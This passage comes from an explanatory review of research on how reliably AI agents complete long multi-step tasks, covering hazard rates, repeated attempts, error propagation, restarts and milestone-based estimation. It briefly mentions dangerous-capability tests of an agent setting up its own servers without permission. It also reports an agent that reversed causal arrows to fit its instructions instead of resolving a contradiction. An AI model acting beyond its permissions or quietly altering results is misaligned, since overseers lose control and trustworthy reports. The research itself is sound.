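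The 74.4% therefore averages two worlds where models nearly always fail and seven where they nearly always succeed. The product rule can account for one very hard subtask at the end of a chain only if models also fail that subtask when they attempt it alone. A company with jobs like these would learn more from checking how the agent reports its results than from better scores on the other 19 subtasks.

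### Failure rates that fall as a task goes on

METR's tasks don't come with a list of steps, so researchers have looked for dependence in how success declines with task length. If every minute of work carries the same independent risk of failure, the hazard rate is constant. Ord assumed this in his half-life model, but in February 2026, nine months after publishing the model, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the assumption was probably wrong.

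An analysis by Gus Hamilton had changed his mind. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's results, which is the next simplest curve in survival analysis after the exponential. For an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The new number, *k*, sets the curve's shape. When *k* is 1, the formula is the same as the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. With a *k* of 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the time worked doubles.

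Hamilton's estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every model, and this convinced Ord. He points out that a better fit alone would prove little, because the Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so can't fit worse. He describes the estimates as clustered around 0.6, with a much lower value of 0.37 for humans. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range for the strongest models as 0.6 to 0.9. *k* also hardly changed as models improved. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rate was lower by the same factor at all lengths.

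The three values of *k* give these success rates for agents or people with the same 50% horizon:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical model (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

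With a falling hazard, an agent finishes more of the tasks longer than its horizon than the half-life model predicts. An agent with a one-hour horizon finishes 35% of two-hour tasks, where the half-life model predicts 25%. If it gets through the first hour, it has a 70% chance of getting through the second. On short tasks, the agent is less reliable than the half-life model predicts, and its 99% horizon shrinks from 52 seconds to about three seconds.

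METR's curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, also has a falling hazard rate when its steepness *β* is 1 or less. Hamilton found that it fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two curves are similar near the 50% horizon but differ greatly for very short or very long tasks. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve. This ratio depends on how each curve fits the rest of the data. It is about one fifth for a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 and a log-logistic curve with the same 50% horizon and the same slope at that point.

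Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance. But he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and much useful work needs 99% reliability.

Individual models can also depart from the pattern for unexplained reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 had an unusually long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its *k* to be closer to the human value. Instead, its *k* was similar to that of other models. He suspects noise, since METR has little data on any one model.

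### Falling hazard from a mix of easy and hard tasks

The hazard rate over all jobs can fall even if the agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works through a job. For the agent with two kinds of job, the hazard rate is constant within every job, yet 5.1% of all jobs fail at the first step and only 1.2% of the jobs that reach step 20 fail there. The rate falls because most of the hard jobs fail before step 20, so nearly all the jobs that remain are easy.

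Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original half-life paper, and demographers have long known the same effect in death rates, where the frailest people die first. Zhao works out how far it undermines the reading of METR's curves. Any log-logistic curve with a *β* of 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. This includes curves with the *β* values of roughly 0.8 to 1 implied by the ratios Kwa and colleagues found. The same curve could even come from tasks with rising hazard rates, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

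For a Weibull curve, the fitted *k* is therefore only a lower limit on the *k* within a task. Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard rate and widely varying difficulty, and a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a *k* of 0.53. Someone who saw only that fit would wrongly conclude that the agent became much more reliable as it worked.

A company that gives an agent new two-hour jobs can expect the same 35% whichever explanation is right. The explanations differ in what happens when the agent attempts the same job again. If every run starts out risky and gets safer, the second attempt is as risky as the first. If the first attempt succeeded because the job was easy, the second will probably succeed too.

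### Repeated attempts at the same task

An agent's repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome far more often than they would by chance. In an early example, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was just under 25%. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, its pass^8 would have been 2%. An agent would get both of GPT-4o's results if it always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each of the others.

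Later studies with more runs found the same thing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with each combination of two scaffolds and two settings for the randomness of the output, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table compares some of their results with those of GPT-4o and of the two weakest models that Wan and colleagues tested.

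| Model | Source | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | All succeed, if independent | All succeed, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *τ-bench* | 61% | 8 | 2% | just under 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Wan and colleagues | 68.5% | 5 | 15% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | Wan and colleagues | 80.6% | 5 | 34% | 66% |
| DeepSWE-preview | Bjarnason and colleagues | 34.4% | 5 | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 63.5% | 5 | 10% | 49.1% |

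Retries help less than independence would suggest, for the same reason. If attempts were independent and tasks equally hard, DeepSWE-preview would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and Devstral-2 would solve 99%. They actually solved 53% and 76%. DeepSWE-preview's five attempts all had the same outcome on 63% of tasks, and Devstral-2's did on 73%, compared with the 13% and 11% expected under independence.

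Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their text and go on to use different strategies. Results varied from run to run even with the randomness setting at zero. So agents often reach the same result by different routes, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on the task itself.

METR's data contain the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and success depended only on the task's length and the model's ability. Tasks that take people equally long can evidently differ a lot in difficulty for a model.

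The strongest models that Wan and colleagues tested were even more consistent. Over all 467 tasks, their rates of succeeding on all five attempts were only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower than their success rates on a single attempt. If attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, a model that passed 88% of single attempts would pass all five on only 53% of tasks. A few points of this consistency come from the 18 chains that every model always failed.

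The 19 models also differed much more in consistency than in their best results. The share of tasks that a model passed at least once in five attempts ranged only from 85% to 92%, while the share that it passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The second measure matters more for a company whose agent sends payments or changes records, because a failed attempt may do damage that a retry can't undo.

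In such results, the pass rates measured for individual tasks can exaggerate how much the tasks differ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that these rates vary partly because of real differences and partly because each rate comes from few attempts. An agent with a 61% chance of success on every task would still succeed five times out of five on about 8% of them and appear to have mastered those. The standard estimate of pass^k doesn't have this problem, because when tasks differ only by chance, its expected value is just the *k*-th power of the single-attempt rate.

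This caution applies to a result in *Beyond pass@1*, which tested ten open models on 396 tasks, with three attempts per task in each of two scaffolds. For the strongest models, the variance in pass rates between tasks was at least 2.37 times as large for tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as for tasks of up to five minutes. Longer tasks may be more mixed in difficulty, but the drop in average success could also produce a ratio this large by itself, because the variance must be small when average success is near 100%. If a model passes 90% of short tasks and half of long ones, the variance can be at most 0.09 for the short tasks and 0.25 for the long ones, a ratio of 2.8.

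*Beyond pass@1* also claims that reliability falls faster than in proportion to a task's complexity, partly because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". But if the average success rate per step stays the same, this clustering makes more long chains succeed, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. Long chains would do worse only if confusion became more common as they went on, which would lower the average success rate per step.

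The paper's results also vary with the kind of work. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average share of the work that agents completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. These are partial scores, so they can't be used to test a rule about finishing every step. But they suggest that a document job that takes a person two hours may carry hardly more risk for an agent than one that takes five minutes.

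### Whether a single run gets safer

Zhao tests whether the hazard rate really falls within a task by comparing two attempts at one task with a single attempt at a task twice as long. If the hazard rate is constant, two one-hour attempts expose the agent to the same risk as one two-hour attempt at an equally difficult task. The agent should therefore be as likely to succeed in both one-hour attempts as in the two-hour attempt, however much difficulty varies from task to task.

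Two one-hour attempts are riskier than a single two-hour attempt if failure becomes less likely as a run goes on, because the agent goes through the risky early part twice. If failure becomes more likely instead, the two-hour attempt is riskier because its second hour is worse than its first.

To put this into a formula, Zhao gives each task a difficulty *Z*, so that the chance of success is exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *s* sets the time scale. The chance of two successes is the square of that, which doubles the exponent. Lengthening the task by a factor of 2^(1/*k*) also doubles it. This holds for every value of *Z*, so it survives averaging over a mix of tasks. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding twice is therefore

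*h*₂ = *h* / 2^(1/*k*)

With a constant hazard rate, *h*₂ is half of the ordinary horizon. With a *k* of 0.6 it is less than a third.

Zhao applied this to the individual runs that METR has published, in an older and a newer release. Zhao calculates a 50% horizon of 241 minutes for GPT-5 in the newer release. A constant hazard rate would put the horizon for two successes at about 120 minutes, and a *k* of 0.6 would put it at 76. Zhao's estimate of *k* for GPT-5 implies 175 minutes, with a 95% interval from roughly 142 to 201. This suggests that GPT-5's hazard rate rises as a run goes on, the opposite of what Hamilton's fit seemed to show.

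None of the intervals that Zhao counts as formal evidence, for any model, lies entirely within the range that indicates falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect falling hazard, not proof against it. A separate calculation by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also shows no sign of falling hazard. The horizon for four successes in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, while a constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter.

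The evidence that hazard rises is weaker. Attempts might agree for a trivial reason, such as a server fault affecting every run launched at the same time, and that would look like rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only runs that METR had started in separate batches. Results for all five of the strongest models in the older release still pointed to rising hazard, but so did results for only three of the five models he could test this way in the newer release. When he used all pairs of runs but only tasks for which METR had measured human times, none of the ten strongest models in the newer release had an interval entirely within the range that indicates rising hazard.

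The method also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one. METR never gives an agent the same task at several lengths, so its data can't confirm either assumption. If longer tasks are harder per minute, a *k* above 1 may mean only that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. Agents would then fail long tasks more often without becoming less reliable as a run goes on.

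Zhao suggests an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would run the agent several times on each of several opening portions of one long task, such as its first half-hour, first hour and first two hours. In some runs they would insert a mistake to see whether the agent repairs it or goes on to make more.

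## Do agents repair their mistakes or build on them?

Most component tests grade only the model's first answer, so the score doesn't measure whether the model would have detected a mistake later or whether the mistake would have led to others.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 5% of steps, and any mistake still in place at the end fails the task. Without repair, it completes 0.6% of 100-step tasks (0.95^100). If it repairs 80% of its mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong and it completes 37%. For an error rate *e* and a repair rate *r*, its chance of completing *n* steps is

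*P* = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

If an agent has a 5% error rate, repairing four out of five mistakes helps as much as cutting that rate to 1%. But the agent would score 95% on a component test whether or not it repaired any mistakes.

Now suppose the agent leaves its mistakes in place until a final check, where it repairs 80% of them. If its error rate stays at 5%, it still completes 37% of the tasks. If its error rate rises to 20% after the first mistake, it makes an average of 17 mistakes instead of five and completes only 5% of the tasks. The component score is again 95%, because each test question starts without earlier mistakes.

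### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models' error rates rise in this way. They supplied both the plan and the knowledge so that a model could fail only by carrying out the steps badly. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn, it gets one or more words, looks up their numbers, and adds them to a running total.

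Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families did the task with one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Component tests would not have revealed this, because the models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. If each of these two operations succeeded 99.9% of the time, the product rule would predict that 97% of runs are still free of mistakes after 15 turns. Accuracy declined slowly when the models had to add a given number to their own running total, so keeping track of the total was part of the difficulty. Doing so while also looking up numbers was harder still.

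Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake doesn't make all later turns count as errors, so the models must have become worse at the step itself.

This could happen because the growing text makes any model less accurate, or because the model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

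Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

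Larger models were better at handling long tasks but not planted errors. With a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose.

Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models trained to reason were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why earlier mistakes did not reduce their accuracy. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same effect, at least for the Gemma3 models.

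Two other remedies had limited success. Asking the models to recheck their total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Showing a model only its most recent turns did help, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. But an agent doing the pipeline repair might have to start again if it could no longer see the log it read in step 1.

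Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do within a single turn and still give the right total at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Additions in one turn | Error rate per addition that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The error rates assume a constant chance of error and cover only mistakes that the model didn't correct in its reasoning. GPT-5 can handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro can, but a component test with 500 single additions would probably show at most one or two errors for any of these models. Without reasoning first, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do at most six additions.

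It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in real work. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for runs where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They acknowledge that judging which steps are correct is subjective. An agent may also repeat a failed action because it doesn't know what else to try.

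The running-total task leaves out much of what makes real tasks hard, such as choosing among many actions or several workable plans. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also count a run as failed from its first mistake, even if the model later gets back to the right total, so their main results can't show how often models recover.

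Despite the result for reasoning models, earlier mistakes can still make their work wrong. Reasoning may stop an agent from becoming careless after it misreads the date format, but its script will be wrong unless it notices the mistake.

### A million steps without an error

If earlier mistakes in the context cause new ones, a scaffold can remove the context. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution usually fail with more than five or six disks.

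Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other history. The model returns its next move and the resulting position, and the system passes both to the next call.

The system asks for each move several times, until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single vote is right with probability *p*, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the system chooses correctly with probability

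1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Error rate of a single vote | No voting (*k* = 1) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |

The lead in votes the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* × ln(*s*). With a per-step error rate of 0.1% and a target of 95% success on the whole task, a thousand-step task needs a lead of two votes and a million-step task needs a lead of three. The longer task has a thousand times as many steps but costs only about 1,500 times as much.

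This works only if the system votes on very short pieces of work. With a 1% error rate per move, a 1,000-move answer is completely right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the system would need an enormous number of attempts before the right answer came up often enough to win the vote.

Voting also fails if the model tends to repeat the same mistake on a particular move. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of confusion. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Their system therefore discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted and asked the model again. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

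With these rules and a lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

This result supports the product rule, though it comes from a single run of one puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a random sample of moves and used the formula to choose a model and the number of votes. The run then completed the whole task, as the formula predicted. The forecast could work because every step in the run was like a question in the component test, with a correct starting position and no record of earlier mistakes.

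Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and knew in advance what information each call would need, so the system did not have to work out the steps. But someone repairing the sales pipeline doesn't know at the start which script is broken, and their next step should depend on what they find in the log.

The answers to each step also have to be easy to compare. In the Towers of Hanoi, there is one right move at each point in the strategy, so the system can count identical answers. But two correct conversion scripts will rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide whether different answers are equivalent.

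Agreement also helps only if the model's most likely answer is the right one. Suppose the supplier writes 4 March as 03/04, but the model reads it as 3 April in 70% of its answers. If the system accepts the first answer to lead by three votes, it would choose the wrong date 93% of the time. Requiring a larger lead would make that error even more likely. Comparing the dates with last month's files might settle the question.

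Meyerson and colleagues describe early experiments in which agents also vote on how to divide a task. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication is far more orderly than most work people want agents to do.

### Where longer runs break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied less orderly tasks with a benchmark called HORIZON, which has more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the operating system and database tasks by inserting steps that the agent could not skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. They made longer website and robot tasks by combining several separate ones.

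Across more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, success stayed fairly steady or declined slowly as tasks first grew longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases. Robot tasks were an exception, with success falling steeply from the start. Once success was low, the differences between models shrank in every area except robots.

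A constant failure rate would not produce a slow decline followed by a sharp drop. If an agent succeeds at 80% of subtasks, adding a second subtask lowers its overall success rate by 16 points, adding a third lowers it by 13, and each further subtask lowers it by less. The sharp drop suggests that the agent is more likely to fail later subtasks than earlier ones, as it would be if mistakes led to more mistakes. However, each extension could add a different number of steps, and the added steps may have been harder than the original ones.

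To find out why agents failed, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven categories, and a run could belong to several. Four of the categories also occur in short tasks:

- the environment changes, or the agent doesn't notice a change;
- the agent misunderstands the instructions, or they are unclear;
- the agent relies on a false assumption;
- the agent plans badly.

The other three occur mainly in long ones:

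- the agent ignores an earlier instruction that is still in its context;
- information drops out of its context altogether;
- an early mistake carries over into later work.

One of their examples of a mistake carrying over resembles the pipeline repair. An agent builds a table that mistakenly includes deleted records, then uses that table for every later calculation. All the results are too high, even though each calculation may be correct.

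Wang and colleagues conclude that bad planning and forgotten instructions become the main problems as tasks get longer, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve them. Their evidence for the categories is thin. They compared the language model's labels with one person's on only 40 failed runs. Agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but two human experts agreed less with each other, at 0.61.

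Two studies of coding agents examined what happens before a run fails. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) searched for runs in which an agent states that something is wrong and then continues without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influence which others, and was told that nothing influences the variable U. Its analysis showed two variables influencing U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the instructions, then reversed the two arrows pointing to U in its diagram without asking why the analysis had produced that result.

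They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for this pattern in 44 runs by a Qwen3.5 model on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude flagged 16 runs, and 15 of them failed (94%). Of the other 28 runs, 13 failed (46%).

So noticing a problem does not always lead an agent to repair it. But the flags may mostly show that the agent was struggling. Counting words such as "but", "wait" and "actually" separated successes from failures about as well. When Pandya and colleagues flagged the 16 runs with the most such words, 14 of them failed, one fewer than with Claude's flags. With a second model, Gemma 4, 75% of flagged runs failed, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

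The first flag in a failed run also came late, typically 84% of the way through. By then the agent may already have had little chance of success. The flags could help someone decide when to stop a run, but they don't show that the unresolved problem caused the failure.

The other study, *Coherence Collapse* (2026), divides a coding agent's work into finding the right file, reading the right function and editing it. At each stage, it compares what the agent did with a reference solution. When agents failed because of their edits, they most often reached the right code and then overwrote it or kept changing it. Some of these failures did not depend on the length of the run, so a full context window can't explain them all.

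These agents would score well on a test of whether they can find the right code. They would also pass a test that ended at the right moment, so their problem was changing code they should have left alone. However, a comparison with a single reference solution can count a different but valid solution as a mistake.

Agents can also get stuck for longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it had a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear connection with how full the context was. An average score would not describe either kind of run very well.

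### Whether a recovery score would predict better

One result that Chen and colleagues report suggests that a recovery score would mislead if used alone to predict whole-task success, even if it predicts success better than a score for first answers. In a 2025 study of how models correct themselves without outside help, GPT-3.5 got 66% of answers right at first and corrected 26.8% of its mistakes. The strongest model in the comparison got 94% right at first but corrected only 16.7% of its mistakes.

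If neither model changes any correct answers to wrong ones, GPT-3.5 ends with 75% right and the stronger model with 95%, even though GPT-3.5 corrects a larger share of its mistakes. The study's explanation is that strong models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are harder for them to detect and correct. A forecaster would therefore need both the error rate and the repair rate, as in the formula at the start of this section.

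Even those two numbers may not be enough, because some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. A script that crashes produces an error message. A script that swaps the day and the month may run perfectly. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 5% of steps, as before:

| Kind of mistake | Share of steps | Share repaired | Steps left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces an error message | 4% | 95% | 0.2% |
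| Produces no message | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Both together | 5% | 80% | 1% |

The agent finishes 37% of 100-step tasks. A recovery test limited to mistakes that trigger error messages would show a repair rate of 95%, and applying that rate to all the agent's mistakes would predict a completion rate of 78%. A useful recovery test would therefore also need to include mistakes that produce no error message or other signal from the environment.

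None of the studies in this section compares recovery scores with first-answer scores as predictors. To do so, researchers could give many models the same tasks in two forms, one with a clean start and one with a planted mistake, then check which results better predict how many whole tasks each model finishes. Chen and colleagues' survey gives some reason to expect that recovery depends on the scaffold as well as the model. They report that models correct their reasoning unreliably when they rely only on their own judgement, and that methods that check answers against something else do better.

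### Restarting failed runs from the middle

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured recovery more directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took failed runs by a coding agent, restored the files and conversation to their state at an earlier step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from that step. If this share falls from one step to the next, the action in between did damage that the agent doesn't usually repair.

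The agent used a Qwen3.6 model and could take up to 100 steps. Shen and colleagues ran it eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It always succeeded on 77 tasks and always failed on 28. They chose failed runs from the 21 tasks on which it had succeeded two to six times, because it could do those tasks but sometimes didn't. They could restore 47 of these runs exactly, and generated an average of 331 continuations for each.

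In all 47 runs, Shen and colleagues found a point of no return, after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. Only two of the runs had a clear rise in their chance of success after it had fallen.

This is weaker evidence that agents rarely recover than it looks, because Shen and colleagues had selected runs that failed. If the agent made a serious mistake and then repaired it, the run would often have succeeded and so would not be among the 47. They also started with only eight continuations at most points, too few to detect a small rise.

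Other results from the same experiment suggest that many apparent mistakes do no lasting harm. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to read each failed run and mark the first mistake, then measured the chance of success just before and just after the marked steps. The chance of success did not drop at 64 of the 95 steps they tested, and it dropped by 20 points or more at only four.

Some of these steps may have been real mistakes that the agent would usually have corrected, and others may not have been mistakes. Two of the four models also flagged a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs, which fits either explanation. The measurements are also noisy. With as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, they could easily miss a real drop of ten points.

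The result weakens any study in which a person or a language model explains failures by reading what the agent did. A reader can see that an agent misread a file, but not whether the agent would normally have noticed the mistake two steps later. Wang and colleagues' seven categories have this problem, because an agent can forget an instruction in a run that fails for another reason.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether restarting works better than continuing. Using their measurements to choose when to restart raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, and real restarts confirmed the advantage. Restarting at the step a language model had marked as the first mistake gave no improvement. An agent that is poor at repairing a bad run can therefore still gain from abandoning it, but only if it has a way to determine when to do so.

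## Can whole-task success be estimated from runs that start at milestones?

Shen and colleagues restarted an agent partway through its failed runs to find where those runs went wrong. Researchers also start runs partway through tasks that an agent almost never completes, to estimate how often it completes them from the beginning.

Suppose an agent repairs the sales pipeline on average once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. If they do see one, they will estimate the success rate at 1% or more, which is at least ten times too high. Getting an estimate that is typically within 10% of the true rate would take about 100,000 runs. Few companies would pay for that many runs to learn about a pipeline, but developers want to know rates this low for dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own servers without permission.

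### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a cheaper method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided a task into milestones, which are intermediate states that the agent must reach in a fixed order. According to Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, researchers start the agent many times from each milestone, as if it had already done the earlier work, and record how often it reaches the next one. For a task with three milestones, the last being the finished task, the estimated success rate is

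*P* = *P*(1) × *P*(2 | 1) × *P*(3 | 2)

where *P*(2 | 1) is the chance that an agent at milestone 1 goes on to reach milestone 2.

The milestone method measures these conditional chances directly, so unlike the product rule, it does not require failures to be independent. But the runs have to start from states like the ones the agent would reach by itself.

Suppose the three stretches are equally long and the agent gets through each of them 10% of the time, so it finishes one task in 1,000. With 100 runs per stretch, researchers will see about ten successes in each, and their estimate of the whole-task success rate will typically be off by about half the true rate. These 300 short runs take about as much compute as 100 whole runs, but an equally precise estimate from whole runs would require about 3,400 of them. Whole runs provide very little evidence about the end of the task because about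 90 in every 100 fail in the first stretch and only one reaches the third.

Højmark and colleagues prove that the variance of the milestone estimate is never larger than that of the estimate from whole runs, if every milestone is necessary and researchers do as many runs per milestone as they would have done whole runs.

### Charging for an expert's help

If the agent never gets past one of the milestones, multiplying the observed rates gives zero. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues had an expert help the agent and measured how much help it needed. At each step, the model proposed several next actions, and the researchers ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each. The expert then picked the highest-ranked action that would make progress.

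If the expert picks the proposal at position *i*, the method charges log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, which amounts to giving the step a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). The first proposal costs 1 bit and counts as 1/2, the second costs 2.6 bits and counts as 1/6, and the third costs 3.6 bits and counts as 1/12. The estimate for a task of *k* steps is the product

*P* = 1/(*i*₁(*i*₁ + 1)) × 1/(*i*₂(*i*₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(*i*ₖ(*i*ₖ + 1))

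These probabilities add up to 1 over all positions, but nobody measured them. The position of the first good proposal doesn't show how many of the proposals are good. If every proposal at a step is good, the agent can't fail there, but the method still gives the step only a 50% chance of success. After ten such steps, the estimated chance of success is 1 in 1,024, even though the agent always succeeds.

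A different formula for converting bits into probabilities would not solve this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps, such as printing a line of text, to an easy task. Each step adds to the bit total without making the task noticeably harder, so the easy task eventually has as many bits as a hard one, and no formula can give the right success rate for both.

### How the estimates compared with whole runs

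Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that involved running code, working in a terminal, and solving logic and maths problems. They chose tasks in which each part depends on the result of the one before, which should favour the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 attempted the other four. The researchers ran each whole task 100 times and sampled each milestone 100 times. The agent had to submit an answer at every milestone, and each run from a later milestone continued a randomly chosen run that had succeeded up to that point.

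They graded the whole runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order. The observed success rate then fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven, and the milestone estimate was too low for all ten. These are the results for six of the tasks:

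| Task | Milestone estimate | Whole runs, every milestone in order | Whole runs, right final answer | Expert method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Analyse food sales in a data file | 77% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Work out who gave no gift | 32% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
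| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |

The two columns for whole runs describe the same runs, so in the folder task, 33 of the 100 runs reached the right final answer without passing every milestone in order. Some agents took routes the researchers hadn't foreseen. In a task about running to the Moon at marathon pace, the researchers expected kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour. In other cases a model guessed an intermediate result correctly, or worked it out but forgot to submit it. A forgotten submission is a grading problem rather than another route, but it also lowers the estimate.

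Two of the seven misses were smaller than two percentage points, which sampling error in the 100 whole runs could easily explain. The other five were larger, some of them much larger.

An agent repairing the pipeline could also skip a milestone. If one milestone is finding the point in the log where the job stopped, an agent can fail it and still repair the pipeline by going straight to the newest sales files and spotting the renamed field. More open-ended tasks have more routes that skip milestones.

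The expert method underestimated success on all ten tasks, and its estimates had little correlation with the real success rates. On the doubling task, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of whole runs, but the expert method estimated 0.4%. The task has eight parts, and picking the first proposal eight times gives an estimate of 1/256, or about 0.4%. The estimates were too low even though the researchers left failed expert-guided runs out of the average, which should have raised them.

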